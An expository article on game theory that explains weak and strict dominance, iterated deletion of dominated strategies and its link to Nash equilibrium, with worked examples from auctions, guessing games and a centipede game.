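# Iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies and convergence to Nash equilibrium

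## Dominance, best replies and Nash equilibrium

Iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies is a procedure in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. An analyst deletes every strategy that is never better and sometimes worse than an alternative, then repeats this in the smaller game that remains. In some games this leaves one strategy for each player, and those strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by switching alone. The procedure therefore suggests one way players might reach an equilibrium by ruling out bad strategies, without guessing what the others expect.

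To do their part in an equilibrium, players have to know what the others will do, and the definition of equilibrium does not explain how they would know. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Rationalizability and Iterated Elimination of Dominated Actions*, point out that people can learn this from experience if they play the same game repeatedly, but that it is not clear how they could know it in a game played once, with simultaneous choices. Douglas Bernheim had argued in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984) that rationality alone does not oblige anyone to choose an equilibrium strategy. Ruling out bad strategies seems to require less of players. It also matters for models of people who reason only a few steps ahead, such as the cognitive-hierarchy model. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong claimed in 2004 that play in this model approaches any equilibrium that such deletion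 reaches as players think further ahead.

### A game and its equilibria

A game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the result, scaled so that a player facing risk prefers the option with the higher average, or expected, payoff. A two-player game can be written as a table. The table below shows the Battle of the Sexes, a classic example that also appears in *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011). Ann and Bob both want to spend the evening together, but Ann prefers football and Bob prefers ballet. Ann chooses a row and Bob chooses a column at the same time. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

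| | Bob: football | Bob: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: football** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: ballet** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A belief is a probability distribution over what the other players will do. A best reply to a belief is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given that belief. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will go to the football with probability q. Her expected payoff is 2q from football and 1 − q from ballet, so football is her best reply when q is above 1/3 and ballet is when q is below 1/3. Both are best replies when q is exactly 1/3.

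Ann could also choose at random, for example by tossing a coin. A mixed strategy is a random choice with fixed probabilities, and a pure strategy is one of the original rows or columns. Mixing never raises a player's expected payoff above that of the best pure strategy in the mix, because the mixture's payoff is a weighted average of the pure strategies' payoffs. A mixed strategy is therefore a best reply only if every pure strategy in it is one too. For this reason, Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2025), in *Game Theory*, assume that rational players never randomise. They still use mixed strategies as a standard for judging pure ones.

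A Nash equilibrium gives each player a strategy that is a best reply to the other players' strategies. This game has three. In the first, both players go to the football, and in the second, both go to the ballet. In the third, Ann picks football with probability 2/3 and Bob picks it with probability 1/3, which gives each of them an expected payoff of only 2/3. The first two equilibria are strict, meaning that each player's strategy is the only best reply to the others. The third is not strict, because each player is indifferent between the two venues. For the same reason, no equilibrium in which a player randomises can be strict.

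Deleting dominated strategies removes nothing in this game, because each venue is the best reply for a player who expects the other to go there. Ann and Bob still have to guess which venue the other will choose.

### Strict and weak dominance

We need only a player's own payoffs to say that one of their strategies is bad whatever the others do. The next table, which follows an example in Battigalli and colleagues' textbook, gives Ann five strategies against two of Bob's.

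| Ann's strategy | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 4 | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | 4 |
| **c** | 2 | 2 |
| **d** | 4 | 0 |
| **e** | 1 | 1 |

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, possibly a mixed one, gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Strategy c strictly dominates e, with a payoff of 2 against 1 in both columns. No single row beats c in both columns, since a gives less than c against right and b gives less against left. But playing a and b with probability 1/2 each strictly dominates c, because the expected payoff is 2.5 in either column.

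A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy, again possibly mixed, never gives a lower payoff and gives a higher one against at least one combination of the others' strategies. For example, a weakly dominates d because both give 4 if Bob goes left, but a gives 1 and d gives 0 if he goes right. No strategy strictly dominates d, because none gives more than 4 against left.

Every strictly dominated strategy is also weakly dominated, but the difference between the two matters for equilibrium. Apt illustrates this with a game of two strategies each:

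| | Bob: L | Bob: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: T** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann: B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

For Ann, T weakly but not strictly dominates B, and for Bob, L weakly but not strictly dominates R. The game has three pure equilibria, (T, L), (T, R) and (B, L), none of which is strict. The last two each contain a weakly dominated strategy. Ann can play B in equilibrium because she loses nothing by it if she is certain that Bob will play L. A strictly dominated strategy can never appear in an equilibrium, because the player using it would always gain by switching to the strategy that dominates it.

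### What dominance implies about beliefs

Dominance makes no mention of what a player expects, and best replies are all about what a player expects. Two results connect them. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, is the usual reference for both, though Battigalli and colleagues also credit the statistician Abraham Wald. They hold in any finite game, that is, one with finitely many players and strategies:

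- A strategy is strictly dominated exactly when it is a best reply to no belief.
- A strategy is weakly dominated exactly when it is a best reply to no full-support belief, where a full-support belief gives every strategy of the others a positive probability (and, with several opponents, every combination of their strategies).

One direction of each takes a few lines. Write u(s, t) for a player's payoff from strategy s when the others choose the combination t, and p(t) for the probability that the player's belief gives to t. Suppose a mixed strategy m strictly dominates s. The advantage u(m, t) − u(s, t) is then positive for every t. Under the belief p, the expected advantage of m over s is

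Σ p(t) [u(m, t) − u(s, t)],

which is an average of positive numbers and so is positive itself. Whatever the belief, m does better than s, and s is not a best reply.

Now suppose m only weakly dominates s. Each difference in the sum is zero or positive, and at least one, say at t*, is positive. If the player gives t* positive probability, the sum is again positive and s is not a best reply. A full-support belief gives every combination positive probability, so s is never a best reply to such a belief. If the player gives t* probability zero, s may be a best reply, as d is in the table of five strategies when Ann is sure of left.

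A mixture that weakly dominates s does at least as well as s under every belief, so for each belief some pure strategy in the mixture, other than s, also does at least as well as s. Hence a strategy that is the *only* best reply to some belief is never weakly dominated. In a strict equilibrium, each player's strategy is the only best reply to the other players' strategies, so a strict equilibrium never contains a weakly dominated strategy.

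The converse directions take more work, because they require showing that every undominated strategy is a best reply to some belief. We can plot each of Ann's five strategies as a point, with its payoff against left on the horizontal axis and its payoff against right on the vertical. Her mixed strategies fill in the polygon around these points. A belief about Bob corresponds to a set of parallel downward-sloping lines, each joining points with the same expected payoff, and the best replies are the points of the polygon that touch the highest such line. If nothing strictly dominates a strategy, its point lies on the upper-right edge of the polygon, and we can draw a line through it that has the whole polygon on one side and whose slope gives a belief to which the strategy is a best reply.

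Strategy c, at (2, 2), lies inside the polygon, so no such line passes through it. If c's payoff were 3 in each column, its point would lie beyond the edge between a and b, and c would be a best reply whenever Ann assigned right a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Strategy d, at (4, 0), lies on the polygon's vertical right-hand side. The only suitable line through it is vertical, which corresponds to certainty that Bob goes left.

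Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, instead prove the converses by starting from a strategy that is not a best reply to any belief of the relevant kind and constructing a mixture that dominates it. Both approaches rely on the separating hyperplane theorem, which generalizes the claim that a straight line can pass between two convex shapes that do not overlap.

The second result requires the game to be finite. In an example from Battigalli and colleagues, a player picks a number x between 0 and 1 and receives x if the opponent takes one action and √(1 − x²) if the opponent takes the other. Choosing x = 1 is the only best reply when the player is certain the opponent will take the first action, so no strategy weakly dominates it. But if the player gives the second action any positive probability, some number below 1 does better, so x = 1 is not a best reply to any full-support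 belief.

With three or more players there is a further catch, which concerns what counts as a belief. Must a player treat the others' choices as independent, or may they be correlated? Dean, in *Homework 1*, a problem set for master's students, gives an example with one payoff left for the student to find; the value 5 works. Ann chooses up or down, Bob chooses left or right, and a third player, Cara, has four options with these payoffs to her:

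| Cara's option | Up, left | Up, right | Down, left | Down, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **4** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose Cara thinks that "up, left" and "down, right" each have probability 1/2. Options 1, 2 and 3 then each have an expected payoff of 5, and option 4 gives 4, so option 2 is a best reply and nothing strictly dominates it. This belief makes Ann's and Bob's choices perfectly correlated. Suppose instead that Cara treats their choices as independent, with probability p of up and q of left. Options 1 and 3 then have expected payoffs of 10pq and 10(1 − p)(1 − q). Option 2's expected payoff is always the average of these two, so it can be a best reply only if they are equal, which requires p + q = 1. In that case pq = p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, so option 2 gives at most 2.5, less than the 4 from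 option 4. Therefore no independent belief makes option 2 a best reply, even though nothing strictly dominates it.

The two results therefore need correlated beliefs once there are three or more players, as Osborne and Rubinstein also note. Cara may hold such beliefs because she thinks that Ann and Bob have read the same book on how to play, but does not know which book. She need not suspect them of colluding. With two players, each has only one opponent, so the question of correlation does not arise.

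### Why payoff ties matter

If one strategy weakly but not strictly dominates another, the two must give exactly the same payoff against at least one opposing strategy. Small changes in the payoffs break such ties. For example, d ties with a at 4 against left. If d's payoff there falls to 3.99, a strictly dominates it. If it rises to 4.01, d becomes the only best reply to left, so nothing dominates it even weakly. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) contains the more general result that, for generic payoffs, any strategy weakly dominated by a mixture of the player's other strategies is also strictly dominated. "Generic" here means all payoffs outside a negligible set, so in a table filled with random decimals, the two notions of dominance would almost surely coincide.

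Weak dominance matters because payoffs are not assigned at random, and the rules of many games produce ties. Balkenborg, Hofbauer and Kuzmics (2014), in *The refined best-response correspondence in normal form games*, give as examples auctions, games played in stages, and generally games with many strategies but few possible outcomes.

A second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, shows how this happens. Suppose a bidder values the object at 100 and is choosing between bids of 100 and 80. If the best rival bid is below 80, either bid wins and costs the same. If it is above 100, either bid loses. The choice matters only when the best rival bid lies in between, where a bid of 100 wins at a profit and a bid of 80 loses or, at best, ties. Bidding 120 instead of 100 matters only if the best rival bid is between 100 and 120, and the bidder then overpays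 or, in a tie, risks overpaying. Bidding one's true value therefore weakly dominates every other bid but strictly dominates none of them.

Voting gives a similar example. Suppose three committee members choose between proposals X and Y by majority vote, and all three prefer X. A member's vote changes the result only when the other two split. Voting for X is better in that case and makes no difference otherwise, so voting for Y is weakly dominated. But if all three vote for Y, no member can change the result alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium even though every strategy in it is weakly dominated.

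Ties are even harder to remove in games played in stages. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) defines a strategy in such a game as a complete plan, with a move for every point at which the player might have to act. One of its examples is a sequential version of Matching Pennies. Ann shows heads or tails, then Bob sees her coin and shows his own. Bob wins 1 if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match. He has four plans. If he does the opposite of Ann, he always wins. If he shows tails regardless, he wins when Ann shows heads and loses when she shows tails, so the first plan weakly dominates the second.

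If Ann shows heads, Bob's two plans give him the same payoff, because they differ only in what he would do after tails. Changing the payoffs does not break this tie, because both plans still lead to the same end of the game.

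## Deleting weakly dominated strategies in rounds

When we delete one player's weakly dominated strategies, the other players have fewer possibilities to allow for, so some of their own strategies may become dominated. The order in which we delete strategies can therefore affect whether we reach an equilibrium and which one we reach.

### The procedure

Each round of the procedure removes one or more weakly dominated strategies, belonging to any of the players, from a finite game. The payoffs for the remaining strategy combinations stay the same. In the next round, dominance is checked again against only the strategies the other players still have. The procedure stops when no remaining strategy is weakly dominated. A game is solvable if some order of deletion reduces it to one strategy per player.

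Conventions differ on how much to delete in a round. An analyst can delete every weakly dominated strategy of every player at once, which gives each game exactly one result. If the analyst instead leaves some for later rounds, the same game may have several results. Solvability requires only that some order works, so the analyst may delete any of the weakly dominated strategies in each round, including all of them.

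It might seem that deleting everything at once would always get at least as far. Apt gives a counterexample:

| | Bob: L | Bob: M | Bob: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: T** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

For Bob, L weakly dominates both M and R, because it gives him 1 instead of 0 if Ann plays T, and all three give him 0 if she plays B. Neither of Ann's strategies dominates the other, since T is better against M and B is better against R. If we delete M and R together, Ann gets 0 against L whatever she does, so the procedure stops with both T and B remaining. If we delete only R, T now weakly dominates B, because B did better only against R. We then delete B, after which L gives Bob 1 and M gives him 0, so we delete M and are left with (T, L).

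Other games need simultaneous deletion. Brandt, Brill and colleagues (2010), in *On the Complexity of Iterated Weak Dominance in Constant-Sum Games*, give this one:

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: top** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann: bottom** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bottom weakly dominates top for Ann, and right weakly dominates left for Bob. Deleting top and left together leaves (bottom, right). But bottom is better than top only if Bob plays left, and right is better than left only if Ann plays top. If we delete just one of the two dominated strategies, the other player is indifferent between their own two strategies, so neither can be deleted.

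In a finite game, each player keeps at least one strategy however much we delete in a round. For every strategy we delete, one of the remaining strategies, or a mixture of them, does at least as well against every combination of strategies the other players had at the start of the round. Apt and Simon prove this for dominance by pure strategies. If a dominates b and b dominates c, then a dominates c, so a chain of strategies that each dominate the one before can never return to an earlier strategy. Because the game is finite, the chain must end at a strategy that no other strategy dominates, which we keep.

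A similar argument covers mixtures. Among the mixtures that do at least as well as the deleted strategy in every column, take one with the highest total payoff across the columns. If it included a weakly dominated strategy, replacing that strategy with whatever dominates it would raise the total, which is impossible. So the mixture uses only strategies that stay in the game.

### Why a sole survivor is an equilibrium

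Suppose deletion has left a single profile (one strategy for each player), and call it a\*. Write a\*ᵢ for player i's strategy in it and a\*₋ᵢ for everyone else's. To show that a\* is a Nash equilibrium, suppose instead that player i has a better reply b to the others' strategies:

u(b, a\*₋ᵢ) > u(a\*ᵢ, a\*₋ᵢ).

Since b did not survive, we deleted it in some round. By the result above, some pure strategy or mixture that stayed was at least as good as b against every combination of strategies the other players still had in that round. That includes a\*₋ᵢ, because we never deleted those strategies. A mixture's payoff is an average of its pure strategies' payoffs, so at least one of them, say c, is at least as good as b against a\*₋ᵢ.

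If c is not a\*ᵢ, we deleted c in a later round, and the same reasoning gives a strategy d that lasted longer still and is at least as good as c against a\*₋ᵢ. Each step takes us to a later round, and there are only finitely many rounds, so the chain ends at the one strategy that player i has left:

u(a\*ᵢ, a\*₋ᵢ) ≥ … ≥ u(d, a\*₋ᵢ) ≥ u(c, a\*₋ᵢ) ≥ u(b, a\*₋ᵢ) > u(a\*ᵢ, a\*₋ᵢ).

This is a contradiction, so b cannot exist. Legacci gives a version of this proof for any number of players in *Iterative elimination of dominated strategies and Nash equilibrium*.

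The argument also works when deletion stops early. Apt states the theorem that any equilibrium of the game that remains is an equilibrium of the original game, so deletion never creates equilibria. But a surviving profile need not be an equilibrium. In the Battle of the Sexes, all four pure profiles survive, including the two in which Ann and Bob go to different venues, which are not equilibria.

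The proof requires the game to be finite. In another of Apt's examples, each player names a natural number and receives it as a payoff. Every number strictly dominates all smaller ones, so the chain of better strategies never ends. We can delete every strategy except 0 in one round, and the only remaining profile, in which everyone names 0, is not an equilibrium.

### Equilibria that weak deletion removes

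If weak deletion leaves a single strategy profile, that profile is a Nash equilibrium, but the game may have other equilibria that deletion removed. In the earlier two-by-two game, both players get 1 in every cell except (B, R), where they get 0. Weak deletion removes B and R and leaves (T, L), even though (T, R) and (B, L) are also equilibria. In some games, weak deletion even removes the only equilibrium.

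Strict deletion never removes an equilibrium. If it did, there would be a first round in which it deleted a strategy belonging to some equilibrium. The other players' equilibrium strategies would still be in the game at the start of that round, and a strictly dominated strategy cannot be a best reply to them, so the profile could not have been an equilibrium. In a finite game, strict deletion also creates no new equilibria, so the set of equilibria is unchanged. If only one profile survives, it is the game's only equilibrium.

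Deleting weakly dominated strategies preserves strict equilibria. No strategy weakly dominates a player's strict equilibrium strategy while the other players' equilibrium strategies remain, so no player's equilibrium strategy can be the first deleted. A solvable game therefore has at most one strict equilibrium, and if it has one, every order of deletion that solves the game leads to it. In games without a strict equilibrium, the order of deletion can matter a great deal.

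### How the order can change the outcome

In the next game, Ann has three strategies and Bob has two:

| | Bob: L | Bob: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: M** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Ann: B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

For Ann, M weakly dominates T, because the two tie against L and M is better against R. It also weakly dominates B, because they tie against R and M is better against L. Neither of Bob's strategies dominates the other at first, since L is better against T and R is better against B. There are three ways to begin:

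- **Delete T first.** Bob now faces only M and B. He gets 1 either way against M, but against B he gets 1 from R and 0 from L, so R weakly dominates L. Deleting L leaves payoffs of (2, 1).
- **Delete B first.** Bob now faces only T and M. He gets 1 either way against M, but against T he gets 1 from L and 0 from R, so L weakly dominates R. Deleting R leaves payoffs of (1, 1).
- **Delete T and B together.** Ann is left with M, against which Bob gets 1 from both L and R. Nothing more is dominated, and the game remains unsolved.

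The second-round deletions also matter. If we delete L alone after deleting T, Ann still has M and B, which give identical payoffs against R, so the payoffs are settled but two profiles remain. If we delete B alone, we are back in the unsolved game with M against L and R. To finish with exactly one strategy per player, we have to delete L and B together, while M still has its advantage over B. The same holds with the roles reversed if we delete B in the first round.

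No order of deletion removes M, so the outcome depends on what Bob does. If he is sure that Ann will play M, he is indifferent between L and R. If T is deleted first, he chooses as though Ann might play B but would never play T, and if B is deleted first, he assumes the opposite. M weakly dominates both T and B, so the payoffs don't favour either assumption, but the order of deletion determines whether Ann gets 2 or 1.

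### When the order does not matter

Different orders of deletion can leave different strategies because weak dominance may depend on a single strategy of the opponent. M is better than B only against L, so B is no longer dominated once L is deleted. Postponing a deletion may therefore make it impossible.

This cannot happen with strict dominance. Suppose a strategy s is strictly dominated, but we delete other strategies first. Something that dominates s is still in the game, and it is still better than s against everything the other players have left, so we can delete s in a later round. In *Direct Proofs of Order Independence*, Apt (2010) calls this property hereditary and combines it with a 1942 lemma by M. H. A. Newman to show that every order of strict deletion in a finite game ends in the same place. By Newman's lemma, a process that must eventually stop always has the same end point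 if any two different steps from the same position can be continued so that they meet again.

Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel had already proved the result for dominance by pure strategies in *On the order of eliminating dominated strategies* (1990), and Apt credits Mark Stegeman with an independent proof from the same year. Order independence also holds when mixed strategies can dominate.

In infinite games, the order of deletion can matter even for strict deletion. In the game of naming a number, we could delete every strategy in one round and be left with nothing, or delete everything except 0, or delete one number at a time and never finish. *When Order matters for Iterated Strict Dominance* (Dufwenberg and Stegeman, 1999) shows that order doesn't matter if the strategy sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous. The closed interval from 0 to 1 is compact, for example, but the set of all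 natural numbers is not.

For weak deletion we need a further condition on the game. Marx and Swinkels (1997), in *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, identified one that depends on how ties affect the other players. Whenever a player is indifferent between two of their own strategies, given what the others are doing, everyone else must be indifferent between those two strategies as well. In symbols, for all players i and j, all strategies r and s of player i, and every combination t of the others' strategies,

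uᵢ(r, t) = uᵢ(s, t) implies uⱼ(r, t) = uⱼ(s, t).

If a finite game satisfies a condition usually called "transference of decisionmaker indifference", any two orders of weak deletion that continue until no strategy is weakly dominated lead to equivalent games. Two games are equivalent if they are the same once we remove duplicate strategies (those that give every player the same payoffs as another strategy, whatever the other players do) and ignore the names of the rest. Different orders may therefore leave different strategies, but they lead to the same payoffs.

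The proof in *Iterated weak dominance and subgame dominance* (Østerdal, 2003) shows why. Suppose we delete only some of the dominated strategies in each of k rounds. Under the condition, at most k further rounds can bring us to a game equivalent to the one we would have reached by deleting all of them in each of the k rounds. If nothing is left to delete after the first k rounds, no further rounds are possible, so the two games must already be equivalent. Every complete order therefore ends in a game equivalent to the one reached by deleting all dominated strategies in each round, so all complete orders end in equivalent games.

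Ann and Bob's three-by-two game fails the test because of Bob's tie. If Ann plays M, Bob is indifferent between L and R, but Ann gets 1 from L and 2 from R. Ann's ties cause no trouble. She is indifferent between T and M against L, and between M and B against R, and Bob gets 1 in each of these cases.

To see what the condition achieves, change Ann's two payoffs of 2 to 1:

| | Bob: L | Bob: R |
|---|---|---|
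| **Ann: T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: M** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The dominance relations and the possible orders of deletion are the same as before. We can still finish with L or with R, or with both if we delete T and B together. But every tie is now a tie for both players, and every order ends with payoffs of (1, 1).

Many games with naturally occurring ties satisfy the condition. In the committee vote between X and Y, a member is indifferent between two votes only when the choice does not affect the result, so the other members are indifferent too. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a tie for one is also a tie for the other. Apt and Simon (2023), in *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games*, include the broader class of strictly competitive games, which are two-player games in which whatever is better for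 one player is worse for the other.

The condition also holds for most games played in stages. Marx and Swinkels note in a working-paper version of their article that any such game satisfies it if the payoffs are generic. If a player never gets the same payoff from two different endings, two plans can give that player the same payoff only by leading to the same ending, so the other players' payoffs are the same too.

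A second-price auction fails, however. If a bidder who is sure to lose to a rival's bid of 110 raises their bid from 80 to 90, they still get nothing, but the rival may pay 10 more.

The order of deletion may not matter even if a game fails the condition. If a game has no dominated strategies, for example, there is nothing to delete, whatever ties it contains. For games that fail the condition, Marx and Swinkels define a narrower relation, nice weak dominance, which requires the condition to hold only between the dominated strategy and the one that dominates it. Apt's *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures* gives a simpler proof of their result that the order of nice deletion never matters in a finite game, again apart from duplicates and names.

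In the original three-by-two game, M nicely dominates both T and B, because whenever Ann is indifferent between M and either of them, Bob is too. Nice deletion therefore removes T and B in any order. It cannot remove L or R at any stage, because against M they give Bob the same payoff but give Ann different ones. This leaves M against L and R, with possible payoffs of (1, 1) and (2, 1), the same payoffs that the different orders of weak deletion led to. The game illustrates another of Marx and Swinkels' results, that what remains after nice deletion is an upper bound on what can remain after any order of weak deletion. An analyst who does not want to choose an order can stop there, but the prediction will be less precise.

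### How hard it is to find an order that works

If some orders of deletion solve a game and others do not, we want a way to tell whether a given game has an order that works. Trying every order is impractical for large games, since there are more than 3.6 million orders for deleting just ten strategies one at a time.

If we repeatedly delete strictly dominated strategies until none remain, every order of deletion leaves the same strategies, so we never need to go back and try another order. Searching for dominating mixtures might be slow, since there are infinitely many mixtures, but *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) shows that linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum subject to linear constraints, does this efficiently. The whole procedure takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the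 size of the table.

They handle a single check for weak dominance in the same way. To test a strategy s, look for probabilities on the player's pure strategies that maximise

Σₜ [u(m, t) − u(s, t)],

where m is the resulting mixture and t runs over the opponent's strategies, subject to m doing at least as well as s against every t. If the maximum is above zero, m weakly dominates s. If it is zero, nothing does. So it is also easy to carry out weak deletion in any one order. The difficulty is choosing the order.

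In *The Complexity of Eliminating Dominated Strategies* (1993), Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel compared several such problems for different kinds of dominance and concluded that strict dominance is simple and weak dominance is complicated. According to Conitzer and Sandholm, the paper's main result is that deciding whether some order of weak deletion solves a two-player game is NP-complete. A proposed order is therefore quick to check, but a polynomial-time method for finding one would give polynomial-time methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof covered dominance by pure strategies and used payoffs from 0 to 8.

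Conitzer and Sandholm strengthened this result by showing that the problem is NP-complete even if every payoff is 0 or 1, whether or not mixed strategies can dominate. Mixtures make no difference with such payoffs. If a mixture weakly dominates s, then wherever s gets 1, every pure strategy in the mixture must get 1 too, or the average would be below 1. The mixture also does better than s somewhere, so at least one of its pure strategies gets 1 where s gets 0, and therefore weakly dominates s by itself.

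Their proof turns a logical formula into a game, so that finding a suitable order of deletion amounts to finding truth values that make the formula true. Each variable v in the formula has its own column, and all the variables share one further column. For each v, the row player has one strategy that stands for "v is true" and another for "v is false". We can delete the "true" strategy only after deleting v's column and before deleting the shared one, and the "false" strategy only after deleting the shared column and before deleting v's. So we can delete at most one of the two strategies, and which one depends on which column we delete first.

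The formula is a list of clauses, such as "v is true or w is false", and each clause also has a column. We can delete that column only after deleting a row strategy that stands for one of the options in the clause. We can delete one other row strategy only after deleting all the clause columns, which requires an order that corresponds to truth values satisfying every clause. Conitzer and Sandholm then add three strategies for each player, so that the rest of the game can be reduced to a single profile if and only if that row strategy can be deleted.

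These results concern the hardest games, and the difficulty comes entirely from the freedom to choose an order. If we always delete every weakly dominated strategy in each round, there is no order to choose, and Pauly (2009) confirms in *The Complexity of Iterated Strategy Elimination* that carrying out the rounds takes polynomial time. If a game satisfies Marx and Swinkels's condition, we can find the final payoffs by following any order to its end, since every order leads to the same ones.

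Even then, some questions about order remain hard. Brandt and colleagues studied two-player constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same number and the condition therefore holds. They found that we can decide in polynomial time whether some order deletes a given strategy. But deciding whether some order reduces the game to a particular set of strategies is NP-complete, even if every outcome is a win for one player and a loss for the other. The condition fixes the remaining payoffs, but different orders can still leave different strategies, as the last table shows.

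## Games that finitely many rounds of deletion solve

Deletion solves a game only if at least one strategy is dominated at the start and each round makes further strategies dominated until one outcome is left. Several familiar kinds of game meet this condition. Deletion solves a simple auction in one round but takes more than a hundred rounds for some mechanisms.

### One round

One round is enough if every player has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that weakly dominates all of that player's other strategies. In a second-price auction, bidding one's true value is weakly dominant if each bidder knows what the object is worth to them. Suppose Ann values the object at 100, Bob values it at 60, and both bid in whole numbers. If we delete every bid except these values, Ann bids 100 and Bob bids 60, so Ann wins and pays 60.

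We have to delete both players' bids in the same round. Suppose we first delete all of Ann's bids except 100. Bob now loses money if he bids more than 100 and risks losing it in a tie if he bids exactly 100, so we can delete those bids. He gets nothing from any bid below 100, so he is indifferent between the remaining bids and deletion stops. The price could then be anything from 0 to 99.

One round of deletion also solves a two-person guessing game that Grosskopf and Nagel (2007) studied in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?* Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. Tied players share it. If the numbers are a and b, with a below b, the target is (a + b)/3. This is below their midpoint, (a + b)/2, so it is always closer to a. For example, guesses of 0 and 90 give a target of 30, which is 30 away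 from 0 and 60 away from 90.

The lower number therefore always wins, so a player who names 0 can never lose. If the opponent names a number above some positive number x, naming 0 and naming x both win the whole prize. If the opponent names x, naming 0 wins and naming x ties. If the opponent names a number below x, naming x loses, while naming 0 wins or ties. So 0 weakly dominates every positive number. It strictly dominates only 100, because no opponent can name a higher number.

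This argument fails with three players. Suppose the other two name 0 and 90. A player who also names 0 makes the target 20 and shares the prize with the other player who named 0. A player who names 25 makes the target about 25.6 and wins the whole prize. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, note that a smart player wants a number between the other two if those two are far enough apart. To reach 0, players then have to reason about which numbers the others would rule out, which takes infinitely many rounds.

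### Guessing games with a multiplier above 1

Finitely many rounds of deletion can solve guessing games with three or more players if the multiplier is above 1 and guesses have an upper limit. In *Iterated dominance and iterated best response in experimental "p-beauty contests"*, Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998) used such games, with guesses from 100 to 200 and a target of 1.3 or 1.1 times the average.

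With a multiplier of 1.3, the rounds are as follows:

- **Round 1.** The average is at least 100, so the target is at least 130. We delete every guess below 130.
- **Round 2.** The average is now at least 130, so the target is at least 169. We delete every guess below 169.
- **Round 3.** The target is now at least 219.7, which is above every possible guess. The highest guess therefore wins, and we delete everything below 200.

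A player's own guess affects the target, so we need to check that 130 dominates the lower guesses. Suppose a player raises their guess from a lower number to 130. With n players, the target rises by only 1.3/n of that increase, which is less than half if n is at least 3. The player's guess therefore gets closer to the target by more than half of the increase, while a rival's guess gets closer by less than half, if at all. So the player never loses the prize by making the change, and sometimes wins it. The same reasoning justifies the second round.

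With a multiplier of p, the lowest remaining guess after k rounds is 100pᵏ, until this passes 200. For p = 1.1, the lowest guess rises to 110, 121, 133.1, 146.4, 161.1, 177.2 and 194.9, and the next value would be 214.4, so the game takes eight rounds. By contrast, with a multiplier of two-thirds, the upper limit on guesses after k rounds is 100 × (2/3)ᵏ, which approaches 0 but never reaches it.

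These counts are right for large groups, in which one guess hardly changes the average, but a small group may need fewer rounds. Take three players and a multiplier of 1.3, and call the guesses h, m and l from highest to lowest. The target is closer to h than to m if

1.3(h + m + l)/3 > (h + m)/2, or equivalently 2.6l > 0.4(h + m).

The left side of the last inequality is at least 260 and the right side is at most 160, so the highest guess always wins. Naming 200 is therefore weakly dominant, and one round of deletion solves the game.

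### Games of perfect information

In a game of perfect information, players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. The standard way to solve a finite game of this kind is backward induction. We start at the last decision points, find the best move for the player whose turn it is, and replace each point with the result of that move. We repeat this until we reach the start of the game.

We can carry out backward induction by deleting weakly dominated strategies. David Gale noticed this in 1953, according to *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies*, and Hervé Moulin, Jean-Charles Rochet and Rodney Gretlein developed the connection around 1980. Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, gives the rule for translating between the two procedures. Whenever backward induction rules out a move at a decision point, we delete every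 strategy that can reach that point and would make that move there.

Such a strategy is weakly dominated by one that makes the best move at that point and is otherwise the same. If the other players' choices keep the game from reaching that point, both strategies lead to the same ending. If the game reaches it, earlier deletions have already settled what follows each move, so the best move gives a higher payoff.

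The last step requires that the player is not indifferent between the two moves. A game has no *relevant ties* if, for any two different endings, the player whose choice separates them gets different payoffs from them. Other players may be indifferent. Apt and Simon prove that weak deletion can reduce any finite game of perfect information without relevant ties to its backward-induction outcome. A player may have several strategies left, but they all lead to that outcome, so we can treat them as duplicates and keep one.

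#### A four-stage centipede game

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, analysed a game that Robert Rosenthal introduced. One version starts with two piles of money, one with 4 and one with 1. Ann can take the larger pile, which ends the game and leaves Bob the smaller one, or she can pass. If she passes, both piles double and Bob has the same choice. Ann moves at stages 1 and 3, and Bob at stages 2 and 4. If nobody takes the larger pile, the piles double once more, and Ann gets 64 and Bob gets 16.

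| | Bob: take at 2 | Bob: take at 4 | Bob: never take |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: take at 1** | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Ann: take at 3** | 2, 8 | 16, 4 | 16, 4 |
| **Ann: never take** | 2, 8 | 8, 32 | 64, 16 |

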